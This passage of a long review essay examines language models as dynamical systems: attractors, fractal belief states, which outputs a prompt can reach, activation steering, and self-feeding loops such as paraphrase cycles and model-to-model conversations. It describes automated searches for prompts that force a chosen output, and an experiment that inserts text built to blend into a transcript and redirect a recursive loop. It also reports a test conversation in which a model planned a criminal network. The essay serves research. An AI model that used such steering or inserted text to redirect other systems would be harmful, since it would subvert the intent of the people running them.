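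Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, used a different vector, the log probabilities of all possible next tokens. They argue that when two such vectors are close, removing the text between them would change little of what follows. This isn't necessarily true of the letter in the example above. They found that stacking several successive vectors made a negligible difference to the correlation dimension, after allowing for the added noise.

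For their main measurements, Du and Tanaka-Ishii fed human-written articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy through many models, and the dimension settled near 6.5 as the models' predictions improved. Program code had a dimension of about 5, shuffled text above 10, and explicitly repetitive text 1.83. The value depends on how much context the model is given. For the encyclopedia articles, it rose from about 3 with one token of context to about 8 with 32 tokens, then fell back to 6.5. They therefore describe the dimension as the complexity of a text as perceived by a model. These measurements can't be evidence of an attractor in text generation, because the models weren't generating text. Their earlier paper, *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024), had already noted that the dimension is hard to interpret without a rigorous definition of language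 as a dynamical system.

The evidence that the dimension measures text quality is mixed. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal, repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to twenty questions. The normal answers had an average dimension of 5.04, compared with 3.80 for the repetitive answers, 3.96 for the incoherent ones and 4.51 for the bland ones. Shuffled text has a higher dimension than normal text, though, so bad text can have either a lower or a higher dimension. In another test, on an article with a long list of obscure scholars, the five models with a dimension below 5 invented names, and the two with higher values recalled the right ones. But this was one article, and both successful models came from the same family.

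### Attractors that the method creates

In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) collected final-layer hidden states from 100-token continuations by six models. They reduced the states to the first few principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and grouped them with k-means. They used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters, most often four, and interpret the clusters as basins of attraction. But k-means divides any set of points into as many clusters as the user requests, even if the data has no natural groups.

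Their evidence is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and their average was 0.52. But points spread evenly along a line and split into two halves score about 0.63, so a run that drifted steadily in one direction could score higher than the average run in the study. Showing a basin would require runs that enter the same region from different starting points and stay there.

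Zhang, Dong and Li also shuffled the order of the hidden states and report that the real data had significantly better clusters than the shuffled data. The silhouette score doesn't depend on order, so if shuffling only rearranged the same points, the difference must come from some other part of the procedure. In a regression that predicted how surprising the text was according to another model, removing the cluster score lowered the explained variance only from 54.8% to 54.7%. A second measure, the average distance between successive states, does depend on order. They write that shuffling reduced its effect to near zero, but they report a coefficient of −0.55 after shuffling, compared with −0.96 before, and it was still highly significant. In their main analysis, the same coefficient was positive.

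Plots can mislead in a similar way. Zhang, Dong and Li show paths in two dimensions that wander at first and settle near a cluster by tokens 70 to 100, but two paths that meet in such a plot may be far apart in the hundreds of dimensions it leaves out. A large share of variance in a few principal components doesn't imply an attractor either. A single long path of independent random steps in a high-dimensional space has about 83% of its variance in three components, and it forms a smooth arc when plotted in the first two.

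A model's hidden states may also all point in similar directions. The alignment of 0.81 that Farid found at the first layer of trained GPT-2 means that two tokens' states have an average cosine similarity of about 0.66, compared with near zero for unrelated directions. The states therefore appear to gather in one region, whatever the text. A few coordinates can also be orders of magnitude larger than the rest and barely depend on the input, so they dominate any distance between states. Farid reduced both effects by putting every coordinate on the same scale before looking for recurrences.

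### Reasoning as a noisy path between regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modeled the hidden state at the end of each sentence as a particle that drifts under random kicks. They collected about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight models and kept 40 principal components, which held about half of the variance. A single linear rule for the drift explained 51% of the variance of the next sentence's state. Its errors fell into several clusters, so they let the rule switch among four regimes, which explained 68% on texts not used for fitting.

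They interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, or being stuck in a failure loop. The data are thin for that purpose, with about 40,000 transitions between sentences, or roughly four per text. A regime that lasts many sentences can hardly show up in such short texts. Clumps could also arise because the collection mixes models and kinds of question. The 51% may have little to do with dynamics either, because sentences in the same text share a topic, which makes their hidden states similar in any order. Shuffling the sentences within each text would test this, but their main analysis doesn't include this test.

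A second experiment gives stronger evidence for regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh exposed Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT to misleading prompts in texts of about 50 sentences and asked them after each step whether a false claim was true. The language models' answers usually stayed near one extreme, accepting or rejecting the claim. A three-regime model predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma, better than the simpler models they tried. The paper gives two different sets of figures for those simpler models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

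### Controls

The studies differ in what they treat as a point, and in what they compare their results with.

| Study | A point in the space | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | Final-layer state of the newest token | First layer, random vectors, sampling at temperature 0.6 |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | Log-probabilities of all next tokens | Human text, shuffled text, random vectors, stacked vectors |
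| Farid | Final-layer state, rescaled by coordinate | Three temperatures, a noisy mechanical oscillator |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Final-layer state at the end of a sentence | Simpler versions of their own model |
| Zhang, Dong and Li | Final-layer state in a few components | Shuffled order, shuffled quality scores, random vectors |

Random vectors are the weakest comparison, because almost any text differs from them. Shuffled text keeps the same words but removes their order. Human text is a stricter control for claims about generation, because feeding it through the model produces a path of hidden states in the same space without the model choosing any of the words. If the short diagonals that Jaca and colleagues saw also appeared for human essays, they would reflect repetition in the text and how the network represents it.

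The standard control for claims of chaos is surrogate data, which are random series built to share certain properties with the real one, such as its frequency spectrum. A measure that gives the same result for both is no evidence of chaos. Noise alone can produce a positive Lyapunov exponent. A common method of estimating the exponent finds two moments with similar states and tracks how quickly they separate. In pure noise, if the closest states are a tenth of the typical distance apart, the states that follow them will be about the typical distance apart, so the estimated exponent is ln 10, or 2.3 per step. Measured over ten steps, the estimate would fall to 0.23 per step, whereas in a chaotic system it stays about the same until the distance reaches its limit.

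### Belief states

Computational mechanics, which studies how much memory is needed to predict a process, offers another candidate for the state. Suppose a hidden process generates the text. An observer who knows how the process works but sees only the text can assign a probability to each of the process's hidden states. These probabilities, called the belief state, determine the probabilities of all later text, and the next belief state depends only on the current one and the next token.

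For example, a machine writes A with probability 0.9 in mode 1 and 0.1 in mode 2, and otherwise writes B. After each letter, it changes mode with probability 0.3. Let b be the probability that it is in mode 1. After an A, the new value is

b′ = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)).

Starting from 0.5, the belief is 0.68 after AA, 0.63 after BA, 0.37 after AB and 0.32 after BB. The latest letter determines whether the belief is high or low, the letter before it determines the position within the high or low group, and earlier letters determine the position at ever smaller scales. The beliefs therefore form a fractal with a dimension between 0 and 1.

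Yet the process is not chaotic. If two observers start with different beliefs and see the same letters, the difference between their log odds shrinks by at least 60% with every letter, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative. The fractal comes from a stable rule driven by random letters. Hidden states can therefore have a fractional dimension even in a system where small differences shrink over time.

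In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on text from a known hidden process with three states. A belief about which state the process is in, given the text so far, can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and they could calculate the fractal pattern these points would form. They recorded the final-layer hidden states for all inputs and found a two-dimensional projection that closely matched the pattern. Models with a closer match also predicted the text better. This is stronger evidence than clusters found after the fact, because they could derive the shape from theory beforehand.

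The same test is hard to run on a large model trained on ordinary text, because the pattern can't be calculated without knowing the hidden process behind the text, and nobody knows that process. The belief might also need to be very detailed. If a user may ask for an exact quotation of an earlier paragraph, predicting the answer requires the paragraph itself, so the smallest sufficient state is nearly as large as the text. The final layer also needs to keep only what matters for the next token, so the rest of the belief may be in earlier layers or in the stored results for earlier tokens.

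An experimenter can still run a more modest test, much like the one for polite and rude sailors. They can read a summary, such as the sailor's mood, from the hidden states, pair differently worded texts that share that summary, and check whether the model continues both texts similarly for hundreds of tokens.

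## Which outputs can a prompt make a model produce?

The text in the context window fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, so a person who writes part of that text has some control over the rest. Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, has two terms for the extent of this control. An output is reachable from a given state if some input leads the system to it. A system is controllable if every output is reachable from every state. A heater can bring a cold room to 25 degrees but can't cool it below the outdoor temperature, so 25 degrees is reachable but the room is not controllable.

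For a language model, the state is the text so far, the input is the prompt and the output is the continuation. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the person types the desired output into the prompt. Under plain sampling, every continuation has a probability above zero after every prompt, so every output is reachable in a weak sense. Reachability is informative only under a stricter condition, for example that greedy decoding produces the output, or that sampling produces it with at least a stated probability.

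### Steering a model to a meaning

In early 2023, users got a popular chatbot to make disturbing statements, and its operators limited public access. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone with the right prompts could make such a bot say anything. Because many sentences can mean the same thing, the researchers use meanings rather than single sentences as targets. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that some sorting function treats as equivalent. "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" could belong to one class. The sorting function has to come from outside the text, in practice from human judgements.

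Under one definition, a sentence is meaningful if someone could build it from pieces of text on the internet, and a model is well trained if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it produces with probability θ or more is meaningful. This definition of a well-trained model is very weak because θ can be set higher than the probability of any sentence. No sentence then has to be meaningful, and even a badly trained model qualifies.

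Soatto and colleagues claim that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, which adds little because the softmax already guarantees it. They also make the stronger claim that for every meaning there is a prompt that leads to it almost surely. This rests on a postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings one to one, so that exactly one meaning leads to each meaning. Taken literally, the postulate fails because "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" both lead to "Paris", unless questions with the same answer count as having the same meaning. Controllability requires only that at least one prompt leads to each meaning, but the postulate assumes this too, so the conclusion nearly restates it. They call the postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and consider a direct test infeasible. Their experiments tested whether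 models can judge sentences as people do, not whether prompts can steer the models.

They also prove two theorems about a simplified conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding one token. One gives a condition that guarantees control over the last few tokens. With the rest of the window fixed, each choice of one particular token must make the model produce a different next token, so that the choices together cover the whole vocabulary. No real model is likely to meet this condition, because changing one word before "two plus two equals", for example, would seldom affect the next token. The other theorem gives a condition necessary for control, which experiments can test. Whatever the most recent tokens are, some change to the text before them must be able to produce each possible next token.

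### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues in effect ran such a test later in 2023, on Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched automatically for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's top choice. To summarise the results, they call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passages and targets if prompts of at most k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of the targets.

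When the target was the token that came next in the article, the search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, it succeeded in at least 85%. These targets are fairly easy because the model already gives them some probability. When targets were drawn at random from the model's full ranking of tokens, the search reached only 46% of them in Falcon-7b. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prompts than likely ones.

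A search gives only a lower bound on how many outputs are reachable. Each prompt it finds proves that a target is reachable, but when it finds none, a working prompt may still exist. Falcon has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. The 54% of random targets for which the search found no prompt may be unreachable, or their prompts may just be hard to find.

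*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length makes a given transformer produce a given answer is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but a fast method that always found a working prompt, or showed that none exists, would also give fast solutions to every other problem in NP, so such a method is unlikely to exist. The proof builds a transformer from a logic puzzle, so it concerns the worst case, and prompts for ordinary models may be much easier to find.

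An upper bound requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in each layer. The head's output when only the fixed passage is present can be split into a part that points along the desired output and a part perpendicular to it. The prompt has to cancel the perpendicular part. Each prompt token can cancel at most a length γ, which depends on the head's weights, the passage and the maximum length of the prompt tokens' vectors. If the perpendicular part is longer than k × γ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if that part has length 1 and γ is 0.2, the prompt needs at least five tokens.

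The condition can rule out an output but can't guarantee one. It also concerns the exact output vector of one head, whereas a full model has many heads in many layers and only has to give the target token the highest logit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular text is impossible for a real model to produce.

### Counting prompts

For longer outputs, counting gives an upper bound on the share that prompts can reach, and this bound holds for any model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k prompts of k tokens, and all the shorter prompts together add only a tiny fraction to this. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so prompts of at most k tokens can reach at most about V^k of the V^n possible texts of n tokens, a share of V^(k−n). With GPT-2's vocabulary, prompts can reach at most about one in 50,000 of the outputs that are one token longer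 than the prompt. For a prompt of 10 tokens and an output of 20, the share is at most one in 10^47.

With sampling, at most 100 texts of a given length can each have a probability of 1% or more after any one prompt, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Counting all of these texts as possible outputs multiplies the maximum number of outputs that prompts can produce by at most 100, which is far less than the effect of one more prompt token.

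However, nearly all the unreachable texts are gibberish. The argument can be roughly extended to texts that people might want. Farid's figure for human passages is about 2.9 nats of surprisal per token, compared with 10.8 nats for a random draw from GPT-2's vocabulary, so there are roughly exp(2.9n) plausible texts of n tokens and exp(10.8k) prompts of k tokens. Counting guarantees that some plausible texts are unreachable only when the output is more than about 3.7 times as long as the prompt. If the prompts must also be plausible text, the limit returns to outputs about as long as the prompt.

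A model that copied perfectly would come close to the first limit, because prompting it with "Repeat after me:" followed by any text would make it produce that text. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses this phrase to illustrate how different prompts can lead to the same string. Asking a model to repeat "over the lazy dog" and prompting it with "The quick brown fox jumps" are both good ways to get "over the lazy dog".

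Real transformers fail to copy texts that are long enough. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, explain this with a count of soft prompts, which are vectors that an optimiser can set freely instead of choosing from the embeddings of real tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) had already used a similar argument to limit the share of outputs that a soft prompt of fixed length can reach. Because of rounding, each number in a vector has a limited number of distinguishable values. If there are q such values and a vector has d numbers, m vectors can reach every text of n tokens only if

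n ≤ m × d × ln q / ln V.

If d is 896, q is 1,000 and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one vector could single out texts of up to about 520 tokens. A real token can single out only one token of text, so soft prompts could single out much longer texts. Beyond the bound, the share of reachable texts falls exponentially with length, which fits the observation that models copy almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly. In tests with optimised soft prompts on models of several designs and sizes, the measured lengths were within a factor of ten of the bound.

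Meyer and colleagues also prove that if greedy decoding can't produce a text, sampling produces it with a probability of at most 50%. If a whole text has a probability above 50%, each of its tokens must have a probability above 50% at its step, so greedy decoding would choose every one of them.

### What ordinary requests can reach

People usually want text with some property, such as a formal tone, rather than one exact text. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) estimate which values of such a property a model can produce by sampling requests at random instead of searching for special prompts. They divide the property's range into N bins, draw m random requests and record which bins the outputs fall into. A bin that random requests hit with probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any such bin is at most N × (1 − p)^m. With ten bins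 and p = 0.05, 104 samples keep this chance below 5%. They repeat the procedure from many opening contexts and keep the bins reached from all of them. With enough contexts, nearly every context can probably reach these bins, which is their version of controllability.

In the main test, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B wrote stories to a requested formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a separate model. After each story, an automatic reply gave the requested and actual scores and indicated whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, no model covered the whole range within five rounds, and all three leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth round, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even with the feedback, the scores often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

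A model can cover the range of outputs without giving people what they ask for. Among Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones covered more of the range when the prompt contained no examples. But even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for independent random scores. Results varied by task, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at writing strings of a requested length.

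The guarantee holds only for the chosen requests, contexts and scoring model. An empty bin means that requests of this kind rarely lead there, though another prompt might. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce each level of formality they asked for. The 2023 searches looked for any prompt that works, while these newer tests look at prompts that people might plausibly write.

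### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states, so it can put the network into states that no prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that it almost surely does. Prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states, so adding a random vector to one of them has zero probability of producing another.

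Researchers usually compute steering vectors as Jones does, by subtracting the average hidden state of one set of texts from that of another, rather than choosing them at random. Mishra and colleagues show that even for these vectors, an exact match would require the model's initial weights to come from a set of probability zero. If someone picks a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

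They also tested three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states by trying every vocabulary token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but found no match for steered states even at the first token. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the model's unsteered answer.

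The theorem is about exact equality between hidden states, so it would hold even for a steering vector too small to change any token of the output. Many different hidden states lead to the same next token, so a prompt might still produce the same text as steering. Mishra and colleagues do not determine how closely a prompt could approximate a steered state.

In practice, prompting is often the better way to control text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at three levels of detail. For a personality trait such as autonomy, the first level requires only that the answer express the trait, the second that it do so in a certain manner, such as through self-directed choices, and the third that it use a certain expression, such as "self-authored". Another language model rated how well each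 answer matched the target, followed the instruction and read fluently. The table gives the combined scores, out of 4, for Gemma's personality tasks.

| Method | Trait | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

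Steering matched or beat prompting on broad targets but did worse when the target was an exact expression, where even the trained vector scored below 0.9 on Qwen and Llama. One likely reason is that these methods add the same vector with the same strength everywhere, whereas a prompt affects each token differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) supports this explanation. Its steering method imitates prompting by choosing a separate strength for each token, and it outperformed earlier methods and compared well with prompting on a standard benchmark. Prompting remained stronger on complex instructions.

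### Holding a behaviour over a long text

A prompt can make a model produce a particular token much more easily than it can make the model maintain a behaviour. The token becomes part of the state, so it can affect much of what follows, as when a reply that opens in French continues in French. But the model may drift from the behaviour with each further sentence. If each sentence has a 99% chance of keeping a requested tone, only about 13% of texts will keep it for 200 sentences. Once the prompt has dropped out of the context window, the behaviour can continue only through the text that the prompt led to.

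Yu and colleagues prove a related limit on prompt length. If a model can't complete a long task without a prompt, then with high probability a prompt much shorter than the task won't help, because it has little effect on the later part of the output. If the prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability the model copies the same answer from the prompt for every question that has the same length and last token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

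*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, classifies prompting as open-loop control, in which the input is fixed in advance and nothing corrects the system later, as with a heater on a timer. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heat. Mirostat similarly measures surprisal and adjusts sampling. Soatto and colleagues suggested a closed-loop system for controlling meaning, which would simulate several continuations, estimate the chance of ending in an unwanted class of sentences, and intervene before the text gets there.

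Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, analyse steering in these terms. They show that common steering methods act as proportional controllers, which apply a correction in proportion to the current error. Cruise control of this type lets a car slow down on a hill, because it adds power only while the car is below the target speed. In a one-dimensional version of their model, the error e changes from one layer to the next according to

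e′ = a × (e − u) + w,

where u is the correction, w is a constant disturbance and a measures how much of the error the layer passes on. With a = 1, w = 0.1 and u = 0.5 × e, the error settles at 0.2 instead of zero. Adding 0.1 times the sum of all past errors to u brings it to zero, but it overshoots on the way. A further term that responds to how fast the error is changing reduces the overshoot. In the full model, the sum cancels only the part of the disturbance that steering can influence.

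In tests on 1,000 prompts, this three-term controller reduced the share of toxic continuations by Gemma2-2B from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the best proportional method. For Llama3-8B, it reduced the share from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the best proportional method. It beat proportional steering by at most about one standard deviation across ten runs, so most of the benefit comes from steering itself.

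The feedback in this method runs across the network's layers, and Nguyen and colleagues compute the vectors in advance from averages over example prompts, so the vectors stay the same even if the text drifts after 500 tokens. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) measures the hidden state during each pass and scales the correction to the remaining error. It approximates each layer by a linear map, which worked because the layers' derivatives changed little from one hidden state to another. But its planning does not account for each generated token going back into the input.

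*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts the steering as the model generates tokens, based on the current error and the sum of past errors. The paper proves that the controller is stable for a certain range of settings, assuming that the text responds linearly to steering. That assumption would probably fail in a repetition loop, for example, where each copy makes the next more likely.

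## Do texts and conversations fed back to a model settle into fixed patterns?

People also run language models in loops where each step produces a whole text. A writer may ask a model to rewrite its own draft repeatedly, a coding agent rereads its notes before it continues, and an experimenter can have two chatbots talk to each other. The model still writes token by token, but the surrounding software determines which earlier text it can read. The state is the latest text if each output replaces the last input, or the whole transcript if the software appends each output to one.

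Writers often call the patterns in these loops attractors. The definition of an attractor suggests a two-part test. Runs from different starting points should end up in the pattern, and a run already in it should return to it after a temporary disturbance. Both parts require comparison with undisturbed runs. A habit that shows up in a model's first reply doesn't count as an attractor, because it appears without the loop.

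### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten versions, and the most probable one became the input to the next round. The wording usually alternated between two forms. In one run, GPT-4o-mini switched between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" against a bare majority and calling it a "protection".

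In a study of repeated paraphrasing, the difference between two texts was the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by length. The periodicity score was one minus the average difference between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and above 0.8 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A single paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68, so fresh wording in every round would score about 0.32. A text that stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone can't show a cycle. Better evidence of a cycle is that paraphrases two rounds apart resembled each other more than neighbouring ones did.

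The cycles have a period of two because the model has to change the wording and keep the meaning, and the text it was given in the previous round already meets both requirements. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier text and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds. Choosing the most probable of ten versions also removes most of the randomness, and the cycles weakened when a version was picked at random instead. Polishing and clarifying a text gave similar cycles, as did translating it back and forth, though in translation the language alternates by design.

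Switching at random among four prompts, or alternating among four models, did not end the cycles. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits were synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words. But the score compares each text only with the one two rounds earlier in the same run, so it would be just as high if an edit moved the text into a different pair of wordings. The tests therefore show that a two-step cycle is hard to prevent, but not that a disturbed run returns to its original pair of wordings.

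The first part of the test is also unresolved, because every sentence had its own cycle. To look for a basin, an experimenter could start from several paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all end in the same pair.

### Claude talking to Claude

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on tests of its new model, describes a pattern in conversations between two instances of the model. The conversations began with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the two instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or empty space. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral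 emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Some retellings overstate the finding. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, for example, says that about 100% of open-ended conversations progress to it. In the system card, 90% to 100% is the share of conversations that turned early to the subject of consciousness, and the card says only that "most" reached the final stage.

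The pattern also appeared in conversations that started very differently. In automated tests, another program played a user and gave Opus 4 a role or a task, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network that used cryptocurrency and dead drops, and ended with lines about a gateless gate. This is fairly good evidence for the first part of the test, though most of the conversations did not reach the bliss state within 50 turns.

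The system card reports no test that pushed a conversation off course and then left it alone. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They talked about consciousness and expressed thanks, but usually did not reach the spiritual stage. The bliss seen in thirty-turn conversations therefore depended partly on software that kept prompting for another reply.

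Conversations between later models settled on different topics. In April 2026, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Each began with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centred on the model's uncertainty about its own experience.

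Conversation endings also changed between models. Long exchanges of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji ended 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations, the two instances stayed coherent but kept returning to their failure to end the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on such conversations.

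### Other models, and objections

Informal experiments in February 2026 extended the method to models from about ten other developers, with copies of a model talking to each other for up to 30 turns. The conversations ranged from discussions of engineering, which GPT-5.2 tended toward, to word-for-word repetition. A reader measured the repetition by compressing the transcripts. Transcripts from Trinity Large, an open model, shrank 57-fold, compared with about 11-fold for GPT-5.2 and 12-fold for Claude Opus 4.5.

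Other readers found problems. The instances of Opus 4.5 seemed to know from the start that they were talking to another AI, although the stated system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) only told the model to be a helpful assistant. One reader suspected that the experimenters had used a different prompt for those runs. In another conversation, one instance announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. The reader noted that this message began with the marker that Anthropic's models use for a human's turn, so the model may have confused the speakers. The experimenter replied that this had happened only once and that there had been few repeated runs. It would take many runs to show that such an ending is an attractor.

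A reader who tried the method on GPT-4o got pages of advice on engaging stakeholders. When GPT-4o talked with a mystical persona also running on GPT-4o, both wrote about silence and sanctuary. The same model can thus produce very different patterns, depending on the text that comes first.

### Where debates end

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is a more controlled study in which pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one as supporter and one as opponent. The main results cover seven models, paired with copies of themselves and with each other. Ko and Geiping used an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average vector for its topic so that what remained reflected the model more than the subject.

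Debates between copies of the same model began in a region shared across models, then moved toward a region specific to that model. The same happened when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, and when Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates three times. The regions recur across topics, which supports the first part of the test.

Their measure of how separate the regions are is less convincing. For each model, they divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never fall below 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score less than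 that. The content of the replies is stronger evidence. A separate model rated how often each debater commented on the conversation itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33, and Qwen 3.5, the next highest, averaged 0.12. Anthropic's tests, which used quite different prompts, had also found Haiku 4.5 unusual in this respect, since half of its free conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

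When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. Results ranged from Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, whose replies ended slightly farther apart, to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, whose replies ended 68% closer. Ko and Geiping estimate how far each model moved toward its partner, as a share of the distance between their usual endpoints. Claude Haiku moved least, by an average of 0.27 of that distance, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, by 0.67.

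Chance alone can produce such a pull. The measure starts from the endpoint of one run, which lies off to one side of the model's average. Even if the partner had no influence, a fresh run would usually end nearer the average and therefore nearer the partner. The replies also moved sideways, off the line between the two models, by about 0.8 of its length. If all of this sideways movement were ordinary variation between runs, that variation would also produce an apparent pull of about 0.4. The 24% figure doesn't have this bias, so partners probably have some influence on each other, but a model with a small pull may only vary less between runs. The partner's influence also continues throughout the debate, so these debates can't show whether a model would return to its own region afterwards.

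### How much text moves a loop?

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested temporary disturbances in 30-step loops with GPT-4o-mini. In the main version, the software appends each output to a growing transcript and asks the model to continue. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens of text designed to blend into the transcript but lead it elsewhere. Kaplanski assigned the end of each run to a cluster by embedding the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, and paired each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that had the same prompt.

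Two undisturbed twin runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Adding about 40 tokens of text, or two sentences, was enough for half of the disturbed runs to end in a different cluster from their twins, which is only 15 percentage points above the rate for undisturbed twins. Estimates of this length from three statistical methods were 36, 41 and 52 tokens. The share of disturbed runs that differed from their twins levelled off at about 67%, 32 points above the undisturbed rate. Off-topic text in the same loop had almost no effect at any length.

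A run can differ from its twin without having moved permanently, so Kaplanski counted two more outcomes. In the first, the insertion moves the run out of its cluster and the run is still outside that cluster at the end. The second is stricter and also requires the run to end in the cluster it entered right after the insertion. The results depended on how much of the transcript the model could read.

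| What the model can read | Left its cluster and stayed out | Stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters, up to 400 tokens inserted | At most about 36% | About 16% at every dose |
| Whole transcript, 400 tokens inserted | About 50% | Below 50% |
| Whole transcript, 1,500 tokens inserted | 75% to 80% | 51% |

With the whole transcript, the stricter figure fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens and rose to 41% at 3,000, which seemed to suggest that very large insertions work less well. Kaplanski tested several explanations for the dip. Repeating one text instead of joining different ones gave the same result. About half of the dip came from measuring right after the insertion, when the cluster mostly reflects the inserted text because the model has not yet continued it. After another 50 steps, the figures for the three insertion sizes were 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining dip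 could be chance.

### The memory rule

The inserted text drops out of the limited window within 10 to 15 steps. By the Markov property, it can then affect the run only through what the model wrote while it was still visible. Most runs were back in their original cluster by the end, or had never left it. With the whole transcript, the inserted text remains part of the state, so it continues to affect the run directly. If each step adds about 150 tokens, the model writes about 4,500 over 30 steps. An insertion of 400 tokens then makes up 8% of the final transcript, and one of 1,500 makes up 25%.

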